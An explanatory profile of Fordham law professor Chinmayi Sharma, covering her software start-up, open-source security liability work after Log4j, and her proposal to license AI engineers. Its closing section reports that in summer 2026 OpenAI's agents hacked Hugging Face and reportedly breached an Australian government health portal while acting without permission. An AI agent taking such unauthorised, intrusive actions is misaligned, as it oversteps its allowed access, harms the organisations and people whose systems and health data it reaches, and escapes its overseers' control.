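# Chinmayi Sharma: her career from software and cybersecurity law to AI liability at Fordham Law School

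## Who is Chinmayi Sharma, and how did she move from software to law?

Chinmayi Sharma is an associate professor at Fordham Law School in New York. She writes about cybersecurity, open-source software and artificial intelligence, and about who should pay when technology hurts someone. People in AI policy know her mostly for one article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), in which she argues that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, much as doctors need one to treat patients. David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI*. She also advises the American Law Institute on its project on civil liability for AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's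 profile *Prof Chinmayi Sharma*. The American Law Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its statements of the law. Before law school, Sharma worked in data analytics, learned to program and started a company. After law school she worked as a judge's clerk and a telecommunications lawyer, then took a university post.

### Some legal and software terms

Tort liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm one has wrongfully caused, and the injured person enforces it with a civil lawsuit. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges rather than legislatures developed case by case, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Negligence is the tort of failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them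 an injury the law recognises. A jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care.

Negligence law is awkward to apply to software. Courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses, which are often the only losses a software failure causes. Employers are also ordinarily liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job, so an injured person has good reason to sue the company rather than the engineer.

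Courts judge doctors by a different test, the customary standard of care, which compares their conduct with prevailing practice in the medical community. A professional licence is official permission to practise an occupation, and the body that grants it can take it away. Professionalization goes further than licensing by turning an occupation into a self-governing profession with required training, standards and discipline.

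Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers often maintain it, including code that large companies build their products on. Section 230 is a 1996 US statute that protects online services from most liability for content that other people supply. It does not protect them for material they develop themselves (Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*, 2024). Sharma considers the statute one of the things that complicate lawsuits over AI.

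### Duke, Deloitte and a start-up

For her first degree, Sharma studied public policy and English at Duke University, graduating with highest distinction in 2013, according to the CV that the University of Texas School of Law hosted in early 2023. At Duke, she surveyed North Carolina teachers for her thesis on behalf of the state's superintendent of education, and she held a fellowship for work on child and family policy. The earliest publication on the CV is a 2014 paper in a psychology journal on corporal punishment and how children adjust.

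Sharma's CV leaves out the next few years. Her time at Deloitte and the details of her start-up are known here only from a 2019 interview for *Hot Bench*, a regular column in *Virginia Law Weekly*, the student newspaper at the University of Virginia's law school. She told the paper that she began as a consultant on the analytics team at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, and taught herself to code because the job did not teach her everything she wanted to know. She and a friend later left to found a company that collected data in what the paper printed as "low latency and low connectivity environments". Low latency means that data arrives with little delay, which is normally a good thing, so she probably meant places where connections were slow or patchy. She did not name the company or its customers, or explain how its software worked.

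She gave no dates for Deloitte or the start-up either. She left Duke in 2013 and finished her law degree in May 2019, which normally means starting in the autumn of 2016. She therefore probably had about three years for both.

Later biographies support the basic claim that she started a company. Shortly before she joined Fordham, Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, described her as the founder of a technology company who had built custom software. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and the University of Virginia School of Law both call her the co-founder of a software development company, which fits better with the friend mentioned in the interview. Institutions tend to get such biographies from the person they describe, so this is weak corroboration. Still, the accounts agree with each other, and two law-school classmates signed an early 2018 article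 that describes her as a former programmer.

She told the newspaper that she was interested in coding, but more interested in "whether we ought to be building the things we were building". That question, she said, gave her a reason to leave and take up the place at Virginia she had been putting off.

Her other reason for going to law school was that, eight or nine months into the start-up, she began to think nobody would take her seriously "without better cards in my hand". People saw a woman in technology with an English degree and assumed she worked in sales and couldn't be a coder. She thought this was quite unjustified, but she still had to deal with it, and a law degree offered her a credential as well as a place to ask her question.

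Both reasons come from a light-hearted student profile, about three years after the decision. By then she had spent much of law school promoting technology law, so hindsight may have made the story a little neater. The doubt she gave as her first reason seems to have been about software in general. She did not mention AI, and she and her friend were building tools for collecting data.

### Virginia

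By her second year of law school, Sharma knew that she wanted to pursue cybersecurity law, according to *New Club on the Block*, the article in which she, Philip Doerr and Irina Danescu introduced their new student society. She found plenty of interest in the field among students and professors, the article says, but nobody whose job it was to organise events, find employers or teach law students the technical side. To fill that gap, she launched the Law, Innovation, Security & Technology Society (LIST) in the autumn of 2017 with Doerr, a former consultant, and Danescu, who had worked on military cybersecurity at the RAND Corporation. On her CV, Sharma lists herself as founder and president, and LIST as the school's first student organisation for technology law.

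AI was on the society's agenda from the start. The three founders opened their article with moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, systematic bias in AI systems, and physical attacks carried out through computer networks. Their first spring programme included a panel on AI and criminal justice, as well as talks on net neutrality and autonomous vehicles. So Sharma was thinking about AI by early 2018 at the latest, but it was one subject among several, and she had chosen to focus on cybersecurity.

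LIST grew quickly. Gordon (2018) reported in *Spotlight* that by November 2018 it had placed more than thirty law students on pro bono projects with outside organisations. One was the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington research group for which Sharma had written a 2017 report on how companies decide whether to share data. LIST also joined computer science students to run MetaCTF, an all-day cybersecurity contest that mixed technical problems with legal, business and policy ones. Law students who had never programmed tried coding problems and basic cryptography. Jeremy Gordon, who wrote the *Spotlight* report and later became the society's president, had little technical background when he joined. Sharma told *Virginia Law Weekly* she hoped the club would become prominent enough that the school would hire more professors who worked on technology, or that existing professors would teach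 more of it.

Her largest project at Virginia was Digital Democracy, a one-day symposium on 25 January 2019 that she organised as online development editor of the *Virginia Law Review*. LIST sponsored it with the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The University of Virginia School of Law announced speakers from Amazon, Uber, Mozilla, the CIA and the American Civil Liberties Union. Separate panels covered antitrust law and the largest technology companies, whether data-driven tools entrench racial bias, and cooperation between government and industry on national security. Sharma told Tang and Hargen, in *Law at the Cutting Edge*, that she wanted the day to show that technology was "the connective tissue for all areas of the law" and not a niche for fringe academics.

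The keynote speaker, Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, suggested treating social media companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, is legally required to put another person's interests first. Sharma's later proposal for AI engineers also borrows a duty from an older relationship of trust, though that may be coincidence. Two other speakers have clearer links to her later work. Andrew Selbst, who spoke on the bias panel, wrote an article on negligence and AI that she cites in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Benjamin Wittes, who joined the national security panel by video, edited Lawfare, a publication on law, national security and technology that she later wrote for.

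When Sharma graduated in May 2019, she received the Robert E. Goldsten Award for Distinction in the Classroom, which the faculty gives to the graduate who has contributed most to class through recitation and discussion (University of Virginia School of Law, 2019). In 2017 she was on the team that won the southeast regional round of a national intellectual property moot court competition, and in 2018 she took second place for best oralist at another competition.

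### A clerkship and telecommunications practice

Sharma clerked in Roanoke from January 2020 to January 2021 for Michael F. Urbanski, chief judge of the federal district court for the Western District of Virginia. Clerks at district courts, which are the federal trial courts, research the law for the judge and help draft opinions. This work is confidential, so Sharma's part in any particular decision is not public.

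From February 2021 to April 2022, Sharma was an associate at Harris, Wiltshire & Grannis (HWG), a telecommunications law firm in Washington. The firm describes itself in HWG's *Telecom* as representing communications and information technology companies before courts, Congress and regulators. According to her CV, Sharma represented major technology companies in rulemaking and adjudicatory proceedings before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the United States.

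Rulemaking is how the FCC sets rules for a whole industry, and much of it is done in writing. According to the FCC's public guide, the agency first publishes a notice that explains the proposed rule, the need for it and the legal authority behind it. Anyone may then file comments, normally for at least 30 days, and a round of reply comments lets each side point out flaws in the other's filings. Lawyers can usually also meet the officials who will decide, as long as they file a written summary of what they said. If the commissioners will consider the matter at a public meeting, these contacts must stop about a week beforehand.

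The FCC must give reasons for its final rule and respond to the significant points in the comments. If the rule departs from the proposal in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated, the agency must invite comments again. A company that dislikes the rule can ask the FCC to reconsider or waive it, or challenge it in court. The FCC tells commenters that it cannot rely on claims without supporting data, and it asks them to propose alternatives. A company's lawyer therefore spends much of her time looking for weak assumptions in a proposal or a competitor's comment, and giving the agency evidence for an alternative her client prefers.

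Adjudication deals with particular parties, such as whether a company may have a licence or has broken a rule. HWG's *Wireless* lists licensing, approvals for new equipment, enforcement cases and disputes over radio interference among the firm's work. Sharma's CV does not name her clients or cases.

She names some of the policy questions she analysed for clients: Section 230, privacy, broadband infrastructure, and competition rulemaking at the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency for consumer protection and antitrust. She doesn't list AI. Section 230 and privacy both concern what a technology company owes to the people its products affect, a question that later became the centre of her scholarship. Her fifteen months at the firm are good evidence of which rules she had to learn, but they don't reliably show what she thought of them, because lawyers in private practice argue their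 clients' positions.

In May 2022 she left legal practice for two posts at the University of Texas. Fordham hired her from there the following year, as Fordham Law News announced in *Fordham Law School Welcomes Three New Faculty Members* (2023).

| Dates | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2013 and about 2016 | Consultant, analytics team, Deloitte | Virginia Law Weekly |
| Between 2013 and about 2016 | Co-founder of a software start-up | Virginia Law Weekly; later biographies |
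| January 2020 – January 2021 | Law clerk to Chief Judge Michael F. Urbanski, Western District of Virginia | CV, University of Texas School of Law |
| February 2021 – April 2022 | Associate, Harris, Wiltshire & Grannis | CV, University of Texas School of Law |
| May 2022 – 2023 | Scholar in residence, Strauss Center, and lecturer, University of Texas School of Law | CV, University of Texas School of Law; Fordham Law News |
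| Autumn 2023 – present | Associate professor, Fordham Law School | Fordham Law News; Institute for Law & AI |

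## What did she work on in cybersecurity before Fordham hired her?

In May 2022 Sharma became a scholar in residence at the Robert Strauss Center for International Security and Law, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, and a lecturer at the university's law school. She taught a seminar on internet law and policy and a course on computer crimes. At the Strauss Center she ran an interdisciplinary cybersecurity programme, mentored graduate students and organised events such as Cyber 9/12, a national competition in which student teams respond to an imaginary cyberattack. According to her law school CV, she was also setting up a cybersecurity clinic, where students would do supervised work for outside clients. This involved finding clients, drawing up a budget, applying for grants and designing the course.

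### An early article on APIs

When Sharma arrived in Texas, she had published one law review article, about companies that share data and later stop. She also wrote a 2017 report for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding Corporate Data Sharing Decisions*.

In June 2019, a month after graduating, Sharma wrote *Concentrated Digital Markets, Restrictive APIs, and the Fight for Internet Interoperability*, in which she argued that large platforms were using application programming interfaces, or APIs, to shut out competitors. An API is a set of rules for requesting information or services from another program. For example, when someone searches for nearby restaurants, their computer sends Google a latitude, a longitude and a search radius, in that order, and Google returns each restaurant's name, location and rating. If the computer sent the longitude first, the map would be wrong. Companies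 therefore publish instructions telling outside developers what they can request, in what format and on what terms.

A young platform benefits from keeping its API open, because outside developers build products on it that bring in users and data. Once the platform is dominant, Sharma argued, extra traffic is worth less to the company than keeping possible rivals away from its data. The company controls the API, so it can change the terms on its own. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and within months changed Instagram's API so that users could no longer cross-post their photos to Twitter. People had to go to Instagram to see the photos, and Twitter lost some of its best material.

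Sharma thought traditional antitrust law was poorly suited to this kind of harm. She turned to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the commission act against "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Her model was data security, where the commission had brought case after case against individual companies until the results amounted to a rough standard for everyone else. She wanted it to do the same for APIs, perhaps starting with Facebook.

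But an open API also gives outsiders access to users' data, so a company can have honest privacy or security reasons for closing it. The commission would have to tell those reasons from a wish to hurt a rival, and the word "unfair" is too broad to give engineers much warning of which closures would be illegal.

### Log4j and the digital commons

Sharma's main research project in Texas was about open-source software, which anyone could use but too few people maintained. In *Open Source Software* (2022), an episode of the podcast Tech Refactored from the University of Nebraska's technology centre, she called it "sanctioned plagiarism" and said it was dear to her because she used to be a programmer. Her own first project was a simulated magic eight ball, which she put online and assumed nobody ever used.

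She set out the argument briefly for Lawfare in July 2022 and at length in the *North Carolina Law Review* the next year, after interviewing people at open-source foundations and at companies including Google, Microsoft and GitHub. *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Sharma, 2023) opens with Log4j, ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs to log errors and other events. It is free and maintained by volunteers. In December 2021 a Chinese security researcher warned of a flaw that had been in Log4j since 2013, soon known as Log4Shell. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to log a specially written line of text. Belgium's defence ministry shut down part of its network, and Quebec took thousands of websites offline.

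A free fix came quickly, but many organisations were slow to use it. Nearly two weeks after the discovery, 30% of organisations had not begun to look for the flaw in their systems. After four months, 60% of the affected devices were still vulnerable. Iranian hackers got into one US federal agency through Log4j as early as February 2022, and the agency didn't know until government specialists scanned its systems in April.

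Some of Sharma's figures call for caution. She writes that attackers successfully exploited the flaw in nearly half of the world's corporate networks within five days. According to the headline of the news story she cites, they had targeted that many, which is a much weaker claim. Later in the article, she cites the security firm Sophos's view that a coordinated response had averted mass exploitation. Many of her other numbers come from companies that sell security tools and so benefit if the problem looks large.

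An industry study Sharma cites found open-source code in 97% of the 2,409 codebases it covered, and 78% of all the lines of code were open source. Open-source code saves programmers time. Someone who needs a button that right-justifies text can copy a free version in minutes and spend the day on something customers will pay for. But at least 23% of open-source projects have only one developer contributing code, and 94% have fewer than ten.

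In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more of it. Copying software doesn't use it up, but in Sharma's account the time of the people who maintain the code runs short. Every company that relies on a project would be better off if someone kept it secure, but each would rather leave the expense to the others. Many also assume that plenty of people are already checking a popular project.

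Two other problems make this worse. If a flaw shuts down a water utility, the public bears much of the harm, so the company that supplied the software has too little reason to prevent such flaws. Nobody has mapped which systems contain which projects, either. Maintainers don't know who uses their code, and customers often don't know that the software they bought contains it.

### Who should pay, and how

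Sharma puts the burden on companies that build open-source code into the products they sell. They are what economists call the least-cost avoiders, the parties who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Unlike a cupcake shop that buys the finished software, these companies choose the code, can check it before anyone else depends on it, can record which products contain it, and can send customers a fix.

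She most sharply criticizes companies that profit from open-source code without helping to maintain it or taking basic precautions, which she calls "Irresponsible Consumers." She would treat flaws in their products as the law treats defects in cars, where every business in the supply chain that could have found and fixed the defect is liable to the injured person. The developer who gave the code away would owe nothing. She told Tech Refactored that if she picked strawberries by the roadside and sold a shortcake that poisoned people, the grower would not be at fault.

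A 2021 executive order required companies selling software to federal agencies to supply a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. Companies that didn't sell to the government could ignore the order. Sharma thought the list useful but compared it to the ingredients on a snack, which help only a customer who knows which ones are dangerous.

She wanted the government to start by designating open-source software as critical infrastructure, alongside sectors such as energy and dams. The government gave election systems that status after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and Congress then paid for better election security. Designation would give open-source developers access to grants and threat information, but Sharma admits it wouldn't let the government force a private company to do anything.

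On the podcast, she pressed hardest for a census of the open-source code inside critical systems. She suggested that the Census Bureau might run it, since the law requires businesses to answer its surveys. The Department of Homeland Security's attempts to list critical assets had gone badly, and one version included a petting zoo.

Sharma then proposes mandatory security standards. She points to nuclear power and the electricity grid, where federal regulators imposed binding rules after the Three Mile Island meltdown and the 2003 blackout. Companies that fell short would face liability, with two exceptions. The first, which she takes from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, would protect a company that had complied in good faith from lawsuits over attacks by foreign states, major criminal groups or terrorists. The second would protect companies from liability for flaws in libraries they had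 diligently helped to maintain. This is clever because it gives a company a selfish reason to pay for upkeep that also benefits its competitors.

### The case against vendor liability

Sharma said on the podcast that the part of the paper on liability drew the most pushback. One objection is that if code is speech, the First Amendment may limit the government's power to regulate how people write it. She replied that by this reasoning, nothing involving technology could ever be required to meet a standard.

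The comparison with cars also has practical limits. Bad brakes injure people, whereas a flaw in accounting software usually costs them money or exposes their data, which again raises negligence law's trouble with purely financial losses. A hacker's crime also comes between the vendor's carelessness and the harm. Congress could address both problems by statute, and Sharma wants legislation, but the car analogy doesn't settle what such a statute should require.

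Log4Shell is also an awkward example for part of her argument. Nobody publicly identified the flaw for eight years, so a vendor that checked Log4j against lists of known problems in 2015 would have found nothing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught it in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. That finding is a reason to fund maintainers, while the case for liability is much stronger for the months after December 2021, when companies failed to install a free fix.

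Liability for vendors could also burden volunteers. Sharma cites a developer who received more than 100 questions from an employee of Epic Games, which wanted to use his free software. Companies that could be sued over such code would have more reason to send questionnaires like that. Volunteers can also leave. When two large registries, the sites from which programmers download open-source code, told maintainers of their most popular projects to use two-factor authentication, some threatened to quit. Sharma took this as evidence that voluntary measures would not be enough. It also shows how little extra work some volunteers will accept, which is a good reason to apply new rules only to those who profit from the code, as she insists.

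Funding the work directly would avoid some of these problems and cost little by the standards of infrastructure. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group, estimated that its plan would cost $147.9 million over two years, and companies had pledged $30 million of that. Sharma wanted public money too, and doubted that donations would ever cover the need while other companies could use the code for free.

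### Lawfare, the working groups and the move to Fordham

The Lawfare article made a shorter version of this case, with more emphasis on companies that ignore available fixes. *Open-Source Security* (Sharma, 2022) described Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library. Two full-time developers maintained the library's more than 500,000 lines of code. They released a fix the day the flaw became public, but more than 41,000 devices were still vulnerable eight years later. The article also described the breach at Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which exposed the personal information of nearly 150 million Americans after the company failed to install an available fix. In both cases, more money for maintainers would not have helped once the fix was out.

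In early 2023, she was working on another piece for Lawfare, *DeFi-ing Market Power*, about open protocols. Its title suggests that it returns to the subject of her API article.

Sharma also took the open-source argument to policymakers. In July 2022 she joined a closed-door Atlantic Council roundtable with senior administration officials on the place of open source in the national cyber strategy. She belonged to the Council's working group on open source as infrastructure until January 2023, and was also a member of a Transatlantic Cyber Forum group on what governments should do about open-source security. The Atlantic Council group met in private, so her contributions are not public, but she said on the podcast that in conversations of this kind most people were "scared to even bring up the term liability" and saw government as a source of nudges or money. That suggests she wanted more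 regulation than most of the people she spoke with.

The Biden administration took a position close to Sharma's in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy. It called for legislation making companies liable for insecure software, and said responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product. Sharma added a passage to her article welcoming the strategy. Her influence on it is hard to judge. Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, had compared software fixes to car recalls in May 2022, two months before her Lawfare article, and she cites him for the idea.

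Fordham announced her appointment on 1 August 2023. Fordham Law News listed her fields as cybersecurity, surveillance, computer crime, torts, administrative law, and criminal law and procedure. It described her Lawfare writing as mainly about cybersecurity and surveillance, and it did not mention AI.

She had discussed AI in public by then, as her CV lists an appearance on a *Cyberlaw Podcast* episode called "AI Off the Rails", but none of the articles on the CV has AI as its main subject. The CV dates the episode, number 443, to February 2022, but the correct year is probably 2023, because the CV dates episode 430 to November 2022. Torts is the more surprising entry on Fordham's list, because she had taught internet law and computer crime in Texas. Her closest law review work to torts was her argument that software vendors should pay for the harm their products cause.

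## Why did she turn to AI engineers, and what does she propose?

Sharma was already working on AI when she moved to Fordham. While still in Texas, she appeared on an episode of the *Cyberlaw Podcast* that was partly about the Bing chatbot's odd behaviour, and she helped explain why such systems were better at ad-libbing than at getting facts right. The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses AI on Cyberlaw Podcast* (2023) announced the episode on 24 February. A biography on Just Security, written when she was about to join Fordham, lists AI among her research and teaching fields.

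The licensing idea followed at the end of that year. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), which Lawfare published on 12 December, she argued for turning AI engineering into a profession. The same month she discussed a "brand new article" on the subject on Techdirt's podcast. A full draft was online by 25 March 2024, when the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted its abstract in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) on his blog, Schneier on Security. The *Washington University Law Review* published the final version, *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, in March 2025. In the draft abstract, engineers would agree on technical standards, and in the final abstract they would agree on ethical standards as well.

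Sharma explained where the idea came from in a November 2024 interview with Sapientia, a magazine of Fordham's Center on Religion and Culture. She had attended a conference on trust and safety in AI, where participants discussed how hard it is for one person to tell that a system is harming them. The harm may show up only in data from many users, which the company holds. A plaintiff who sues over a badly designed product must also show that a better design was possible, which is hard for someone who doesn't know how the product works. Medicine and accounting have the same gap in knowledge between experts and the public. Sharma asked who in the technology industry had the missing information and concluded that it was the engineers, whose interests differ somewhat from their employers'.

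In the first footnote of her article, Sharma thanks participants at a Stanford conference on trust and safety for helping her develop the idea, so this may not be the conference where she got it. She also says that the Knight Foundation funded the research.

We can only guess at other influences. ChatGPT appeared a few months before the Bing podcast, and the article describes its release as the start of a race between companies, but she didn't mention it when *Sapientia* asked what had interested her in the topic. In the Lawfare piece, she cited the previous month's turmoil at OpenAI as a sign that voluntary self-governance fails, but it was so recent that it was probably an example rather than the cause. Her 2019 remark about whether programmers ought to build what they were building fits the proposal well, but it may not have led her to it.

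### Bad engineering, and why she thinks the usual remedies fail

The article opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers built to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. One review that Sharma cites covered 731 systems and found five that performed adequately in reliable studies. Another examined 62 and found none fit for clinical use. Developers had built, tested and deployed some tools within four weeks. Sharma blames the failures on poor data, weak methods and the decision to sell half-finished products to desperate hospitals.

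She divides such failures into technical errors, which make a system inaccurate, and ethical errors, which make it illegitimate. Predicting house prices in Oaxaca with data from Seattle is a technical error, while training a chatbot on posts from 8chan, a forum notorious for bigotry, is an ethical one. Her best example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Yet among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher risk score. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can be equal on both measures. Someone has to choose between them, and Sharma objects that engineers now do so with little training for it.

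She doesn't expect customers to force an improvement, because they can't see how the product works. One company's restraint doesn't help much either. Google built a tool for identifying strangers by their faces and held it back as too dangerous. Clearview AI then released one, even though by her account its founder had no real AI engineering talent and relied on free code and published research.

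Sharma thinks regulators are too slow, can't match the industry's pay for experts, and listen too much to the largest companies. Her example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. When governments adopted those thresholds, no widely available model met them, though many were already causing harm.

Lawsuits have their own obstacles. Victims may never learn that AI harmed them, or may each suffer too little for a court to act. If they do sue, they must prove what went wrong inside a system that nobody fully understands, and the company may invoke Section 230. Sharma still wants regulation and litigation, but doubts they are enough on their own.

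### What the licence would involve

Her proposal starts with education. Few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, but accredited degrees would have to. Graduates would then need a licence to build commercial AI products. In 2023 Sharma left open whether Congress or the states should create the licence, and described a licensing body made up of AI engineers. By 2025 she preferred a federal board that included members of the public.

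The board would first decide who counts as an AI engineer. People who train a model clearly qualify, but she leaves open whether those who compile the data or test the result do. Boards and professional associations would then write detailed rules of practice. Her example is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which thousands of experts drafted, tested and opened to public comment over six years. Colleagues or members of the public could report engineers who broke the rules, and a tribunal could fine them, require further training or revoke their licences. People harmed by bad engineering could also sue for malpractice.

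Sharma expects engineers to benefit from her proposal too. An engineer told to skip a safety test could refuse on the grounds that it would be malpractice. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, and would then have their own reason not to ask for risky work. The licence would also belong to the engineer, who could take it to a new company. She argues that licensing companies or models instead would tie talent to the firms that already dominate.

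Academic researchers and contributors to open-source projects would not need a licence. Sharma compares them to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory and so are not practising medicine. This matches her earlier view that people who give code away should not pay for what others sell. But it leaves a gap. In her own Clearview example, the people who supplied the free code would not need licences, however predictable its use, though Clearview's engineers would. She says other regulation of research and open-source work may be warranted.

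### A faulty hospital tool under two legal tests

Suppose a company sells a tool that checks chest scans for pneumonia. Its engineers trained and tested it on scans from two large city hospitals. A rural hospital with older scanners buys it. The tool marks a patient's scan as clear, the doctor relies on that result, and the delay in treatment badly injures the patient.

Under ordinary negligence law, the patient would normally sue the company. The jury would ask whether a reasonably careful developer would have tried the tool on older scanners first. The company could show that its competitors don't do this either. But following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry is too careless, as Bryan Choi, a law professor who works on software liability, explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024). The patient must also prove that the extra test would have prevented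 the injury, and the company might try to blame the doctor.

Suppose the law treats AI engineers as professionals, and the patient sues the engineer who approved the tool. Under the customary standard of care, other engineers testify about accepted practice, and the jury cannot find that practice too lax. If competent engineers normally test such tools only on scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the patient loses, but if the profession's rules call for a trial on the buyer's own scanners, the patient has a strong case. An engineer who follows a respectable minority view also avoids liability.

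The customary standard can therefore be harder or easier on the defendant than ordinary negligence. In *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), Choi calls it a fallacy to think of professional care as simply a higher standard. Sharma presents the test to engineers as protection. Under it, a jury can't assume a surgeon was careless just because a patient's broken leg healed shorter than the other. But if the industry's habits are as bad as she says, the test would also protect bad engineering until the board raised the standard. The medical precedent may be weakening too. Choi cites a 2000 article arguing that courts were gradually moving doctors back towards ordinary reasonable care.

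Malpractice law benefits injured people because they can sue over purely financial losses, which the law usually bars, and professionals can't use contracts to avoid liability.

Sharma uses the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, to show who would be responsible for a product that many people built. According to Sharma, the main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he wasn't managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

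In the hospital example, the person who approved the tool couldn't blame the team that collected the scans. That person would have a strong reason to ask where the scans came from, and could cite their licence when refusing to sign. The committee was also disciplining a member, so it didn't need a plaintiff who could prove a loss. But taking away an engineer's licence doesn't compensate the patient.

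### Does the field have standards to enforce?

Sharma writes that Choi doubts whether a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. She replies that the field should professionalize for those same reasons, since a profession would force it to mature.

Choi's argument is slightly different. He thinks courts should defer to professional custom when experts disagree, bad outcomes are unavoidable and society can't do without the service. A lack of agreed standards therefore counts in favour of treating AI engineers as professionals. But he had doubts about doing so, because AI work might prove easier to standardize than ordinary software and society did not yet depend on it. For the time being he preferred strict liability, which makes the responsible party pay even if it took care, as American law once did with aircraft. It was easier to argue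 that society didn't depend on AI in early 2024 than it is now. By September 2024, Choi thought customary care was arguably the better fit, because practices were still changing so fast.

Other critics tell Sharma that the field is too new. She answers that engineers already know how to check data for bias and how to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, while some people build models without basic statistics. That is enough to justify a minimum standard. It helps less with a hard choice like the one in COMPAS, where a court could learn from custom what engineers usually do, but not whether it was fair.

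Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether the licence is needed. She says courts won't apply the customary standard without one, while he says licensing is neither necessary nor sufficient. She seems right about how courts have behaved, since a federal court in 1992 tied malpractice to licensing and professional codes. Choi is mostly arguing that courts should reason differently.

### Who would guard the guardians?

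Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some licensing rules are hard to defend. Sharma notes that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Professionals who control a licensing board can keep newcomers out, treat colleagues leniently, or lower the standard that they themselves must meet.

She would split the board evenly between practising AI engineers and others, fund it properly and open its disciplinary process to the public. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that exposed a state dental board to antitrust law. That decision may not help much, because she wants a federal board and antitrust law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies. Most of her safeguards also require sustained attention from a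 government she considers slow and easily captured by industry.

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* describes how the growing use of software in systems that affect public safety led to calls for licensing. In May 1999, after the Texas engineering board asked for help with an exam, the council of the ACM, computing's main professional society in the United States, declared that licensing software engineers was premature and wouldn't be effective. "Premature" is a weaker objection after a quarter of a century, but the vote suggests that Sharma might find little enthusiasm for licensing. She told Sapientia that doctors had also lobbied against licensing until a flood of lawsuits changed their minds, and she expects something similar to happen in AI.

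### Lawsuits, and code that AI writes

She thus predicts that most victims will struggle to win in court, but that public anger will eventually produce enough lawsuits to frighten the industry. The second prediction looks plausible. In *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026), two tort scholars describe a first generation of cases over chatbots and self-driving cars and expect far-reaching litigation across the states. The first prediction could still hold despite new lawsuits, because filing a claim is much easier than winning one.

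Abraham and Sharkey challenge her reasoning about proof, arguing that courts can often judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the AI reached its answer. The pneumonia patient, for instance, needn't explain why the tool misread the scan if a sensible test would have exposed the problem. Sharma's worry about Section 230 may also be overstated, since Choi reports substantial doubt that the statute covers text an AI system generates itself. The federal rules on who may sue, another obstacle she cites, don't bind state courts, where much tort law develops. Her case is strongest for harms that victims never notice or that are spread thinly over many people. Those harms would also be hard to address through malpractice suits, which still require an injury and a cause, so the disciplinary tribunal would have to handle most of them.

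It is also unclear who would hold the licence once AI writes most of the code. Under the Hyatt rule, it could workably be the human who approves the product. Choi points out that building a modern AI model involves little hand-written code, and that the important judgements concern data, settings and tests. But a signature means little if the engineer can't review what the machine produced. And if a company needed only a few people to sign, the licence would give those few great power to refuse, while most of its staff stayed outside the profession. That would make it harder to change the culture of the whole field, as Sharma hopes to do.

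### Reception and the October 2026 interview

"Some people love the paper, some people hate it," Sharma told Sapientia, adding that she had meant to provoke. She replied to critics who said licensing would chill innovation that research could continue freely and that she was content for fewer bad products to reach the market. Schneier had mixed feelings and doubted the idea was feasible. Technology and engineering podcasts also discussed the proposal, including *A Hippocratic Oath for AI?* (Hendrix, 2024) and Engineering Matters' *#316 What Can AI Engineers Learn From Medical Professionals?*, which featured her alongside a guest from a British engineering institution developing its own professional approach to AI.

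The proposal has received no more official attention than a mention at the Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, by David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta. Sharma thanks Harris in her first footnote for his insight into the proposal, so he already knew her work.

By October 2026, public debate had shifted to AI agents that act without permission. In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), Fordham's news site described how OpenAI's agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face that summer and reportedly breached an Australian government health portal. In her article, Sharma had briefly mentioned "rogue AI agents" as a long-term threat and said the technology didn't exist yet. "Honestly, I did not really expect it to be this soon," she told Gosier.

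She now said that slowing down was important, but doubted the United States would do it unless rival countries agreed to do the same, since China was producing comparably powerful models. In the article, the race is mainly between companies, and licensed engineers help to slow it by refusing unsafe orders. Her point about China is also a problem for that plan, because if American labs won't slow down alone, they will also resist a licence that delays their products.

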